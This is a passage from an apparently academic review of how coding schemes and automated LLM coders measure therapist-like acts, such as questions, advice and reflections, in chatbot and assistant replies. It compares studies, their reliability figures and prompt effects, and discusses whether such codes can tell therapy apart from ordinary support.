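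This matters for assistants because they tend to write long, warm and orderly replies. A long reply has more room for therapeutic acts, so a coder may correctly find more of them in it. But the coder would be wrong to give a higher rating for skill when the extra text adds nothing.

Researchers can test this with pairs of original and edited replies. In the email example, they could replace "That sounds exhausting" with four sentences of sympathy that show no further understanding of the user. Since the MITI separates empathy from warmth, the empathy rating should stay about the same. They could also pad the breathing advice to three times its length, or make the reply blunter while keeping its content. Human raters should score the same pairs, since they may have similar weaknesses. If only the model's scores rise with the padding, those scores partly reflect length.

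### When the coding model changes

Companies update their models often and sometimes withdraw them. Yim and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT application, where researchers can't fix the exact version or settings. With seven examples, GPT-4o's ICC for the client's most common level fell from 0.77 in one phase of the study to 0.57 in a later one. The team suggests that differences in how the researchers chose the examples, changes to ChatGPT and random variation all contributed, but no one can separate their effects using the study's records.

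Chen and colleagues compared models more systematically. Overall agreement varied little between models, except on emotion. GPT-4o-mini's ICC averaged 0.61 across nine emotions and was only 0.45 for fear, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.74, so they switched to Gemini for the emotion scores and kept GPT-4o-mini for the rest. A researcher who changed models halfway through a study could mistake the resulting difference in scores for a change in the clients.

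If an automated coder finds reflections in 20% of an assistant's replies in May and 30% in June, but the coder's developer updated it on 1 June, the update may explain some or all of the rise. Recoding the May replies with the new version would show how much. Researchers can also keep a fixed set of hand-coded conversations and score it again after every update, checking each code separately. Chen and colleagues recorded the exact version of each model and published their prompts, which makes such checks possible for as long as the old versions remain available. Models that researchers can download and run themselves, such as those used by Pillai and colleagues, do not change unless someone replaces the file. Using them also keeps confidential transcripts off other companies' servers.

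### From spoken sessions to typed chat

Most of this validation used spoken therapy sessions. An automated coder that does well on their short turns could do worse on an assistant's long replies, with their lists and drafts, and its coefficient from therapy sessions would not show this.

Some of the evidence comes from conversations that are closer to chats with an assistant. Shah and colleagues trained their classifiers on typed conversations, although the counsellors were human volunteers. Kiuchi and colleagues used conversations between models, but experts rated the simulated clients an average of 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness and described them as compliant, formal and repetitive. Real users interrupt themselves, change the subject and stop replying. None of these studies measured agreement on real people's conversations with a general-purpose assistant, so they don't show how far agreement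 would fall there.

Measuring how accurately a language model codes assistant conversations requires trained people to code a random sample by hand and compare their codes with the model's, separately for each code. The sample has to include conversations that have nothing to do with distress. In a therapy session, almost every restatement of what the client said is a therapist's reflection, so a model used only on sessions has had little chance to mistake an ordinary restatement for a reflection. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and the assistant answers "So you want the total to update whenever you add a row", a model that relies on the wording will code the answer as a reflection.

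## What assistants do when their replies are coded

Three studies published between 2024 and 2026 coded what language models write to people in distress and compared it with what therapists do. The two earlier studies found that models ask too few questions and give too much advice, while the most recent found that models ask far too many questions. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers instructed the models and which therapists they chose for comparison.

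### GPT-4 in the role of a therapist

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, all since superseded. They told each model to act as a professional therapist and mirror the style of the therapist's earlier replies, an instruction based on prompts shared in Reddit's mental health forums. To avoid exposing real clients to the models, they had each model write the therapist's next reply in transcripts of therapy videos from YouTube. They also had GPT-4 play the client in new conversations of up to 20 turns.

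GPT-4 then coded the replies for 13 behaviours. Six were kinds of reflection, such as reflecting a client's emotions or strengths, and three were kinds of open question. The others were problem-solving, planning, psychoeducation (teaching the client about symptoms or treatment) and normalising, which covered reassurance and sympathy. For comparison, the team coded 259 human conversations, mostly motivational interviewing. Earlier researchers had rated 155 of these as high quality and 104 as low.

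In the revised version of the study, Chiu and colleagues report that GPT-4's rate of problem-solving was 31.9 percentage points above the average for human therapists, while good and poor human sessions differed by only 9.2 points. GPT-4 asked about clients' experiences and emotions less often than the average therapist, by 14.2 and 9.5 points respectively. However, all four models reflected clients' needs and strengths more often than even the good therapists did.

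Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often behave more like therapists do in low-quality sessions than in high-quality ones. This fits the models' advice, but the full results are more balanced. The study also compared when each behaviour first appeared and how the models responded to different kinds of client statement. Averaged over all three analyses, GPT-4 fell on the high-quality side of the human average in 34% of comparisons and on the low-quality side in 32%, with no clear difference in the rest. Only GPT-3.5 fell on the low-quality side more often than on the high-quality side.

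The automated coder was also fairly inaccurate. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true labels it found, was 58% across the 13 behaviours. Its accuracy was 95% for questions about emotions but 76% for questions about experiences. The 32-point gap in problem-solving is probably too large to come from coding errors, but some of the smaller differences may not be real.

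The most useful experiment for interpreting later studies changed only the prompt. When the team told GPT-4 to focus more on questions that let clients express their experiences, its rate of such questions rose from 29.9% to 57.0%. Telling it to focus less on solutions reduced its problem-solving from 47.6% to 26.5%. The other models responded less consistently. GPT-3.5's problem-solving hardly changed, and the larger Llama 2 asked slightly fewer questions about experiences when told to ask more.

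### Therapists and chatbots answer the same messages

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) tested the versions of seven chatbots that were publicly available on 1 May 2024. Three were assistants (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet), two were companions (Replika and Pi), and two were platforms where users create characters (Character.ai and Chai). The team sent each chatbot two scripts of five or six messages. In one, someone is caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the other, someone describes depression and social anxiety and then mentions suicidal thoughts.

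Seventeen licensed therapists answered the same messages in an online form, as if they were texting a client. A doctoral student in clinical psychology and a researcher without clinical training then coded all the replies, using MULTI items as labels for single messages. The study reports that they trained together until they reached high agreement, but it gives no coefficient.

| Average number per person or chatbot, both scripts | Therapists | Chatbots | P value |
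|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for elaboration | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.001 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | 0.003 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Psychoeducation | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.045 |
| Sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| Naming an emotion | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.78 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if therapists and chatbots did not differ. With eight tests, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. Only the differences in elaboration and suggestions, which also matter most here, have P values below that.

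The chatbots wrote 1,415 words on average and the therapists 393. The chatbots made more suggestions per reply but fewer per 100 words (0.52, compared with 0.76 for the therapists), so the comparison depends on the unit. The count per reply is probably the better measure, because a person in distress receives whole replies. The therapists asked for elaboration more often by either measure.

Scholich and colleagues also showed the therapists conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without naming the chatbots. The therapists praised the validation and reflection but thought the advice came too soon. One pointed out that nobody had asked whether the writer had known the girlfriend for a week or for three years. In the script with suicidal thoughts, however, they wanted the chatbots to be more directive, so a high rate of suggestions is not always a fault.

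One advantage of the study is that nobody instructed the chatbots to imitate a therapist. But only three of the seven were assistants, and the averages combine all seven. The user messages were also scripted, so if a chatbot asked how long the couple had been together, the next message did not answer. A real user might have answered, and the chatbot might then have asked more or given better advice.

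### Ten moves in therapists' and models' sessions

In 2026, Baldo and colleagues, who all work for the health technology company Sword Health, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They classified each turn by its function, assigning it one or more of ten "moves" derived from MULTI. For example, "What evidence supports that idea?" counts as a challenge, even though it is phrased as a question, because its main purpose is to test a belief.

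Five licensed psychologists who had not helped design the categories labelled 868 turns from 19 human sessions in a published collection of cognitive and behavioural therapy, which includes demonstrations made for training. Their agreement, measured as the average Krippendorff's alpha between pairs, was 0.627. It was lower, at 0.522, on 863 turns from 18 sessions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had led with another model as the client.

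The automated coder was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which labelled each turn five times and kept the majority label. Its average alpha with the psychologists was 0.644 on the human sessions and 0.567 on the model-led ones. It did slightly better than a typical psychologist on both, but was also less reliable on the model-led sessions. Neither the psychologists nor the coder reached Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67.

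The researchers used this coder to compare therapists with models in two settings. In the first, each model read a human session up to the therapist's next turn and wrote that turn. The researchers then restored the therapist's actual words before the model wrote the following turn. In the second, the models led whole sessions with clients that GPT-5.2 simulated from 40 invented profiles. The table gives the three models' average act profile in each setting. The agreement column covers all the sessions the psychologists labelled.

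| Move | Psychologists' alpha | Therapists | Models continuing human sessions | Models leading sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry (seeking information or detail) | 0.71 | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Shared understanding (reflecting or validating) | 0.65 | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Skill building (practising a skill together) | 0.59 | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Psychoeducation (explaining how something works) | 0.58 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
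| Action planning (agreeing on a next step) | 0.59 | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Challenge (testing a belief or pattern) | 0.34 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Interpretation (suggesting a hidden cause or meaning) | 0.45 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Goal setting (choosing what to work on) | 0.58 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Process alignment (checking how the session is going) | 0.33 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Supporting change (strengthening hope or motivation) | 0.19 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

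The psychologists agreed least on supporting change, process alignment and challenge, so the small differences on those moves mean little. The difference in inquiry is large, and the psychologists agreed most on that move.

One of the human sessions illustrates the extra inquiry. A client says their marriage recently ended and they feel very low and anxious. The therapist suggests starting with the depression and asks whether that sounds right. The models wrote 16 replies at the same point, and the coder labelled 14 of them as inquiry only. Typical questions were how long ago the divorce had happened and what had been hardest about it.

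Models that continued human sessions did almost as much skill building as the therapists (7.6% compared with 8.3%). But skill building usually takes several turns, and the models mostly carried on an exercise that the therapist had already started. When the models led a session themselves, the rate fell to 0.3%. A researcher who tested them only on existing transcripts could wrongly conclude that they teach skills as readily as therapists do.

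Some of the gap between 56.6% and 18.2% for shared understanding may come from the difference between speech and typing. Baldo and colleagues' manual allows brief acknowledgements such as "mm-hm" and "right" to count towards shared understanding, and these are rare in typed replies. The researchers acknowledge that comparing speech with text may account for some of the differences they found.

An act profile also leaves out the order of the acts. In one human session, the therapist planned a step 42% of the way through, spent about 55 turns mainly asking questions, and returned to planning at 86%. In a session it led, GLM 5.2 planned steps five times between 53% and 69% of the way through, then once more at 91%. Two sessions with equal shares of planning could still feel very different to a client.

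### Offering the moves as tools

Baldo and colleagues then tried to make the models reply more like the therapists. They made each move available as a tool, a function the model can call while preparing a reply. Before every turn, the model had to choose at least one move, and the tool returned short advice on how to carry it out before the model wrote its reply. For comparison, the researchers put the same descriptions of the moves into the prompt without requiring the model to choose any.

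They measured the average difference between each model's profile and the therapists', in percentage points.

| Model | No list of moves | Moves in the prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |

The tools worked much better than the prompt alone, perhaps because they forced a choice at every turn and gave advice just before the model wrote. Across the three models, inquiry in human sessions fell from 64.4% to 44.1% of turns, and shared understanding rose from 18.2% to 36.4%. The researchers also checked whether the models made the same move as the therapist at each point. In 63% of cases with the tools and 55% without them, at least one of the model's four attempts at a turn matched the move that most psychologists had marked.

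The effect was much smaller when the models led the session. Inquiry fell only from 46.0% to 43.2%, and skill building rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, still far below the therapists' 8.3%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the models continuing a human-led session.

The psychologists also agreed more closely on model-led sessions when the model had used the tools (alpha 0.599 versus 0.522). This may be because a model writes a clearer example of a move when it has chosen the move first. That would make the session easier to code but no more helpful. Baldo and colleagues caution that a more human profile is not proof of competence or safety. The therapists in their transcripts practised cognitive or behavioural therapy, and another school would have given the models a different target.

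### Too few questions or too many

Scholich and colleagues found that chatbots asked for elaboration about half as often as therapists. Two years later, Baldo and colleagues found that models continuing human sessions made inquiries more than twice as often as therapists. Newer models may ask more questions, but the studies also differed in several other ways.

The prompt is the most obvious explanation for why the models asked many questions and did little psychoeducation. Baldo and colleagues told the models to act as a clinician, write at most two sentences, and do one thing per turn: ask a question, reflect, or propose a focus. They added that "A single question with no preamble is a valid turn" and told the models to dig into specifics. They did not list teaching a skill or explaining how anxiety works among the options. A model that followed these instructions closely would behave in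 roughly the way they found.

A therapist could reflect what the client had said and ask about it in the same turn, and the coder would record both moves, but a model that obeyed the prompt had to choose one. If it chose the question, the turn added to its count for inquiry but not for shared understanding. Therapists averaged 1.17 moves per turn and the models that continued their sessions averaged 1.07, so the models combined moves somewhat less often.

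The therapist role alone does not explain why the models asked so many questions. In the study by Chiu and colleagues, GPT-4 had the same role but gave a lot of advice and asked few questions until the researchers added a specific instruction. The prompt can't fully explain the later study's results either, because the average rate of inquiry fell from 64.4% to 46.0% under the same prompt when the models led the session. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate nearly halved, while GLM 5.2 stayed closer to the therapists in both its inquiry and its overall profile.

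The human baselines also differed, perhaps as much as the models did. The therapists in the scripted study answered ten to twelve messages and asked for elaboration 6.6 times, or in about 60% of replies if they asked no more than once per reply. On the same assumption, the chatbots asked in about 30% of replies, close to the 27.4% of turns in which the therapists in Baldo and colleagues' transcripts made inquiries. The same rate of questions can therefore seem too low or normal, depending on which therapists are used for comparison.

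This comparison is rough because asking for elaboration is a narrower category than inquiry. But it makes sense that therapists answering a stranger's first text message would ask more than therapists in the middle of a session with someone they know. The chatbots in the scripted study were in the first situation, and the models that continued human sessions were often in the second. To tell whether a model asks too many questions, researchers need to compare it with therapists at the same stage of the same kind of conversation.

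Both Chiu and colleagues and Baldo and colleagues suggest that the models' behaviour may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce replies that people rate highly. Chiu and colleagues use this to explain an excess of advice, and Baldo and colleagues use it to explain an excess of questions. Either group could be right about the models it studied, but an explanation that fits opposite results is weak without further evidence. A better test would give the same models the same client messages with no instructions, with only the role of therapist, and with that role plus the two-sentence limit. None of the three studies did this.

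### A profile belongs to a model with its instructions

If prompts can change act profiles this much, saying that a model such as GPT-5.6 Terra "asks too many questions" is misleading without also stating the model's instructions, any tools or length limits, who played the client, and what had already happened in the conversation. Even the ranking of models can change. Without the list of moves, GLM 5.2's profile was the closest to the therapists' and GPT-5.6 Terra's was about twice as far away. With the tools, GPT-5.6 Terra's was the closest.

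In the email example, an assistant under Baldo and colleagues' prompt might ask only when the panic comes, leaving out the sympathy, the breathing exercise and the draft. That reply would be coded only as inquiry. A coder could label this reply and the fuller one correctly and still report two very different profiles for the same model.

Developers of other systems already use prompts in this way. *BayesBench* (2026) tests how models' judgements change as a simulated user describes a social conflict. For its longer conversations, the designers used a therapist-style prompt to instruct the model to ask questions and reflect, and not to offer solutions or draft messages. They wanted to stop it from "slipping into solution-drafting mode". They evidently expected a model without that prompt to write solutions, but did not report how often it would have done so.

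Training can have a similar effect. *DiaCBT* (2025) compared a standard model with three trained on counselling dialogues. The standard model averaged 4.46 questions, and the trained models averaged between 7.18 and 9.04. The trained models also held longer conversations, so part of the increase may reflect the extra turns. But the difference was larger for questions that invited clients to elaborate, where the standard model averaged 2.75 and the trained models between 5.85 and 7.41.

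A researcher who tests a commercial assistant through the developer's programming interface may be testing it without the instructions that the company adds in its app. The company can change those instructions without releasing a new model, and users can add their own. A user who writes "act as my therapist" changes the conditions, just as a researcher does by putting the same words in a prompt. An assistant may therefore have one profile with such users and another with users who want help with an email.

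A company's instructions to its model also affect what a profile of the replies can show about purpose. If the company tells the model to reflect feelings and avoid advice, a therapist-like profile is evidence of what the company wanted. If the same profile appears without that instruction, it more likely comes from the model's training or from what users say. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using only the coded replies, so they would need to see the instructions or experiment with changing them.

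### How little coding covers ordinary use

None of the three main studies coded real users' conversations with an assistant. Chiu et al. and Baldo et al. assigned models the role of therapist, and the clients were simulated or came from existing transcripts. Scholich et al. used ordinary products but wrote the users' messages themselves.

Larger and newer studies mostly have the same limitation. According to Axios, the nonprofit Transluce measured 14 mental-health behaviours in dozens of models, using more than 50,000 conversations, all with simulated users. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) also used a scripted distressed user and had the model Grok 4.3 code the replies. Its ten main codes covered behaviours such as giving referrals, asking safety questions and acknowledging the limits of AI, so they do not give a profile of therapeutic acts.

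Studies of purpose-built systems can't fill the gap either. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy* applied the MITI manual to only 12 dialogues, in which three clinicians pretended to be caregivers. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) coded the conversations of 286 real users, but they were talking to a therapy chatbot.

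Some researchers have studied what ordinary models say about real people's problems without using conversations. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) had four models write advice on 11,565 posts from an online forum and compared it with the highest-rated human replies. The human advisers used therapeutic language mainly on certain topics, while the models used it at a more even rate across topics. (The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.99 for the people and 0.39 for the models.)

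For example, one person wrote about a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top human reply called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model asked whether she had tried an open conversation about her feelings. This suggests that models' advice fairly often has a therapeutic tone, even where people on the forum find it out of place. However, the study measured language rather than therapeutic acts, and nobody could reply to the model's question.

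*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) analyses 87 real ChatGPT conversations, totalling 3,328 turns, that one person had about panic and related health worries. They come from an archive covering three years and 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms, and the person used ChatGPT in 31 of them. The detail is valuable, but one person's conversations can't show how an assistant usually responds.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) is much larger than the panic study and includes scores from a depression questionnaire. Its first research question is what people with higher scores bring to ChatGPT, including their topics, disclosures and requests for support. Researchers could study how ChatGPT responds by drawing a random sample of such histories and coding the replies with an established scheme. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this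 for a general-purpose assistant and a broad sample of its users.

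## Whether the codes separate therapy from ordinary support

Suppose a researcher coded a random sample of ChatGPT histories and found reflections in a third of the replies. To judge whether that suggests therapy, the researcher would need to know how often friends, tutors and customer service staff reflect what people tell them. If they do it just as often, the reflections are not evidence of therapy.

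This is a question of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures a quality that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argued that it requires two kinds of evidence. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with a very different measure of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it does not correlate too highly with measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske wrote that "one cannot define without implying distinctions", and researchers have to check those distinctions.

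Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. In the results they reprint, three social subtests, such as memory for names and faces, had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another and 0.36 with three subtests of general mental alertness. The results gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. A therapy score would fail in the same way if it correlated more strongly with warmth or reply length than with clinicians' independent judgements of whether treatment had taken place.

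Elliott and colleagues found agreement between six of the coding schemes, but this is fairly weak convergent evidence because coders applied all six to the same sessions in much the same way. Campbell and Fiske would place such agreement nearer to reliability, which they define as agreement between very similar methods. The comparison also provides no discriminant evidence, since it included only therapy. Research on AI has often failed to check what its labels measure, too. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 papers from computational linguistics and found that half relied only on standard technical measures such as accuracy. Accuracy shows how often a program reproduces its labels, but the labels may not mean what their names suggest.

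### Therapists, doctors and radio hosts

The best evidence that coded acts can separate therapy from other conversations comes from verbal response modes, because researchers have applied them to many kinds of talk. Stiles reports that the mix of modes clearly distinguishes roles, such as doctor and patient, and relationships, such as a medical interview and psychotherapy. Differences between people in the same role are usually small by comparison.

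The same results show why no single profile fits all therapists. The table compares recordings of prominent therapists from three schools with 115 first appointments in which doctors took a history. The doctors' figures leave out rare combinations of form and intent, so they may be slightly low.

| Intent of the utterance | Client-centred | Gestalt | Psychoanalytic | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
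| Reflection | 45.4% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Acknowledgment | 46.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% | 26% |
| Interpretation | 0.4% | 26.2% | 48.7% | 10% at most |
| Question | 2.7% | 19.9% | 12.2% | 43% |
| Advisement | 0.6% | 36.7% | 2.8% | 2% |

One way to measure the overlap between two profiles is to add up the smaller of the two percentages for each of the eight modes. By this measure, the client-centred and gestalt therapists overlap by only 15%. The psychoanalytic therapists overlap with the client-centred ones by 36%, but with the doctors by at least 46%. A detector that looked for "talk like a therapist's" would therefore have to specify which kind of therapy it meant. The recordings were unusually pure teaching examples, and Stiles notes that everyday therapists differ less from one another. Everyday therapists would probably also be harder to tell from other helpers.

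Coding what clients say doesn't help separate therapy from ordinary support, because people describe problems in similar ways to a therapist and to a doctor. Clients use much the same modes whatever their therapist's school, and 60 to 80% of what they say is statements about their experiences and circumstances. In the medical histories, the same kinds of statement add up to 63% of what patients say.

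Stiles also describes a study of psychologists' radio phone-in programmes. The hosts' average profile was closest to those of rational-emotive therapists, who dispute clients' beliefs directly, and of doctors ending an appointment. The callers' profile most resembled that of clients in cognitive-behavioural therapy. Researchers could count these matches as a success for the codes, because the programmes do offer psychological help, or as a false alarm, because a few minutes on air is not a course of treatment. The choice depends on what they mean by "functions as therapy".

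### Friends, professors and lay helpers

Friends use many of the same acts as therapists. *Discovering the Fabric of Supportive Conversations* used Stiles's modes to code 402 conversations about everyday stress between strangers, friends and romantic couples. The listeners' and speakers' turns fell into six types, including questions, advice and reflections. The frequency of each type depended on the person's role in the conversation and on the relationship. The presence of reflections therefore can't distinguish therapy from a talk with a friend, though their frequency might.

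An older study suggests that the rate of reflection might separate therapy from ordinary support. Reisman and Yamokoski (1974), in *Psychotherapy and Friendship*, found that friends discussing a personal problem seldom made the kind of empathic statement that client-centred therapists rely on. The two findings are compatible, since an act can be a recognisable part of friendly conversation and still be rare. But a low rate of reflection would not rule out therapy, as the gestalt therapists show.

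A different difficulty is that studies have found untrained helpers about as effective as professionals. Strupp and Hadley (1979), in *Specific vs Nonspecific Factors in Psychotherapy*, compared experienced therapists with college professors chosen for their ability to form understanding relationships. The two groups' patients, mostly students, improved about equally on average. *On the Relationship Between Therapist Experience and Psychotherapy Outcome* describes a 1979 review by Joseph Durlak of more than 40 comparisons between professionals and helpers without graduate training in therapy. Durlak concluded that the untrained helpers' results were at least as good as the professionals'.

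These results concern outcomes, and the professors could have matched the therapists' outcomes without talking like them. The results still affect the choice of comparison group. The professors had no training, but they met regularly with distressed people in order to help them, which is therapy in purpose. A scheme that scored the professors low and the therapists high would therefore be detecting training. To test whether a scheme detects therapy, researchers need conversations in which nobody was trying to treat anyone.

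### Encouragement and support from assistants

Assistants produce supportive acts without being given a therapist's role. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five models. The conversations began with questions based on Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. The models had minimal instructions in half the conversations and were instructed to be persuasive in the other half. A language model then labelled the persuasion techniques in the replies.

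Under the minimal instructions, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health and 19.6% of replies overall. The overall figure includes the mental health replies, so the rate for the other three topics was lower, at about 8% if each topic supplied a quarter of the replies. Affirmation and appeals to positive emotion were also much more common in conversations about mental health.

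The sixfold difference in encouragement is between topics, and a friend would also be more encouraging about depression than about marketing. To test whether encouragement indicates therapy, the researchers would have had to hold the topic constant and vary the kind of helper. They did compare the models' replies with 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, and encouragement was 9.1 percentage points more common in the models' replies. But that comparison pools all four topics, so it does not show how encouraging people were about mental health.

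These labels are unsuitable as therapy codes for other reasons too. The category "alliance building", for instance, is a persuasion technique, not a measure of the alliance between client and therapist. The users were also simulated. Two people who labelled a sample of the replies had an average kappa of 0.597 across techniques, so the rates for some techniques are uncertain.

*HEART* (2026) compared people and models directly, using categories closer to counselling. Its 300 unfinished conversations came from a collection in which one crowdworker played a distressed person and another a supporter. The researchers used a language model to rewrite 20 of them so that the distressed person was hostile. Twelve people, including some clinicians, and a range of models wrote the supporter's next reply. A language model labelled the replies with 15 strategies, such as validation, reflection, reframing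 a negative thought and suggesting options. Its labels matched human labels well, with an average F1 score of 0.86.

People spread their replies more evenly over the strategies than the models did. The gap between their most and least used strategy was 60 percentage points, compared with 71 to 80 for the model families. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement, probably in part because they were instructed to act as supportive listeners and acknowledge feelings.

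The difference might help a researcher guess whether a person or a model wrote a reply, but that is a separate question from whether the reply is therapy or ordinary support. Both the people and the models were offering support rather than therapy, and both used acts that would earn credit on a therapy coding scheme. Human raters preferred the models' replies in 46.8% of comparisons and the people's in 35.8%, so performing these acts well doesn't indicate therapy either.

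### Acts found anywhere and acts closer to treatment

Some acts are still better evidence of therapy than others. The table sorts them by judgement, because none of these studies measured how specific each act is to therapy.

| Act | Who else does it | What would bring it closer to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Validation or sympathy | Friends, customer service staff | Little that the words alone reveal |
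| Questions about a problem | Doctors, tutors, technical support | Following one symptom across several occasions |
| Reassurance or encouragement | Friends, sports coaches | Little that the words alone reveal |
| Interpretation | Friends, fortune-tellers | Linking several episodes to one pattern and checking it with the person |
| Rehearsing a skill | Tutors, drama teachers | Practising a response to a particular symptom |
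| Reviewing homework | Teachers | Asking how an exercise for the symptom went, then changing the plan |

Validation is the least useful act for distinguishing therapy from ordinary support. It occurs in 97.1% of coded segments from the therapy chatbot Ash, but most people also expect it from a sympathetic friend. Interpretation looks more promising if the category is narrow. Stiles suggests treating reassurance, confrontation and psychological interpretation as subtypes of a single mode. Without those subtypes, "You're being too critical of yourself" gets the same code whether a kind colleague or an analyst says it.

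A detector that relies on the more specific acts, such as rehearsing a skill or setting homework, would miss some therapy. A client-centred therapist may never do either, and 91.5% of the utterances in Stiles's client-centred recordings were reflections or acknowledgments. The detector would also miss many first sessions, when there is no homework to review. Yet it could give a very high score to a mathematics tutor who explains a method, practises it with a pupil and checks last week's exercises.

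### Order, shared goals and continuity

The order of the acts provides information that totals omit. In Stiles's medical interviews, questions fell from 43% of the doctor's utterances during the history to 26% during the examination and 11% at the end. Advisements, which include instructions such as "take a deep breath", rose from 2% to 22% and then fell to 11%. Therapy may have recognisable stages too, but so does ordinary support. The study of friends, strangers and couples found four pairings of turns that occurred more often than expected by chance.

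An agreed goal might separate therapy from friendship better, because a client and therapist usually settle on a problem to work on, while friends often talk without agreeing on a purpose. It would not separate therapy from customer service, since a customer and an airline agent also agree on a goal, such as a refund. The goal would have to concern the person's mental health, and a coder who has to establish that is relying heavily on the conversation's purpose to make a distinction that the acts were supposed to make.

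Continuity has a similar weakness, because friends remember each other's troubles for decades. But friends seldom name a problem, agree on a step, ask later how it went and revise the step. In the email case, a single suggestion to breathe slowly is weak evidence of therapy. The evidence would be much stronger if the assistant asked a week later whether the breathing had reduced the panic, and changed the exercise after hearing that it hadn't.

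Order, goal and continuity together therefore seem likely to separate therapy from ordinary support better than counts do. Requiring all three should produce fewer false alarms than using any one alone, because a tutor has no mental health goal and a friend usually has no plan. It would also miss more therapy, especially single sessions and approaches without a fixed plan. The size of each effect still has to be measured.

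### Two identical transcripts

In a hypothetical conversation, someone tells a helper that they have to give a speech at their sister's wedding and freeze whenever they practise it aloud. The helper asks what goes through their mind, and they say they think everyone will see them shaking. The helper suggests that the guests will be watching the couple, asks for the first two lines, recommends a pause between them, and has the person try again. Finally, they agree that the person will read the speech to one friend before Saturday.

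The first version takes place in a clinic's text-based service, where a person with social anxiety disorder is in their sixth session. The speech is a planned exposure exercise, meaning practice at facing a feared situation until it becomes less frightening. In the second version, the words are the same, but the person has pasted a draft into an assistant because they want the speech to go well.

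Anyone who codes only the words must give two identical transcripts the same codes, however good the coder or the manual is. If one conversation is therapy and the other isn't, the difference lies outside the transcript, for example in the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the therapist's responsibility for what happens next.

One reply is that the two conversations don't differ, since it seems odd to call only the patient's conversation therapeutic if the assistant's user becomes less afraid by the same steps. This is reasonable as a claim about the conversations' form, and perhaps about their effect, but accepting it means giving up on using the codes to find out whether anyone was being treated.

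A more practical reply is that longer transcripts could separate the two cases. The clinic's full record would show five earlier sessions, while the assistant's might show a seating plan and a request for jokes about the groom. Exact matches between transcripts are also rare, and a measure can be useful on average even if it can't separate some pairs. The case proves that transcripts can't always distinguish therapy from ordinary support, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

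### A mixed set, coded blind

Researchers could measure how often the codes fail to separate therapy from ordinary support by coding a mixed set of conversations. The set would include therapy from several schools, conversations between friends, tutoring, customer service, and assistant chats about both distress and ordinary tasks. Some conversations of each kind should cover the same topic. For example, people talk about panic with therapists and friends, with tutors before an exam, and with airline staff when they are afraid of flying. Without this matching, a scheme could appear to detect therapy when it only detects talk about feelings, as a measure of encouragement would in the persuasion audit.

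Before coding begins, researchers would put every conversation into the same written format, cut it to a similar length, and remove job titles, appointment times and statements such as "I'm an AI". Trained coders would then apply the scheme without being told where each conversation came from, and guess the source afterwards. If they guessed correctly most of the time, the blinding would have failed, and their knowledge of the setting could have influenced the codes. The sample should include some series of therapy sessions and some series of chats between friends, so that researchers can test continuity as well as code counts.

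Researchers would set the threshold using the therapy, friendship, tutoring and customer service conversations, because their settings are known. They should leave out the assistant chats, since how to classify those is the open question. Suppose there are 100 conversations of each known kind, and a threshold catches 90 of the therapy sessions. It also catches 45 conversations between friends, 30 tutoring sessions and 5 customer service calls. The overall false alarm rate is 80 out of 300, or 27%, which obscures how poorly the scheme separates therapy from conversations between friends. Researchers would need to report the rate for each kind separately.

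The codes would also need the comparison that discredited the test of social intelligence. Independent clinicians could read each conversation, with the details of its setting put back, and judge how far it amounted to treatment, while other raters scored its warmth. If the therapy score followed the warmth ratings more closely than it followed the clinicians' judgements, the scheme would be measuring warmth. Stiles's work on radio hosts resembles part of this design, but it compared average profiles of whole roles. Monitoring an assistant requires judging each conversation separately, which is considerably harder.

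## Whether a therapist's skill score means the same for a model

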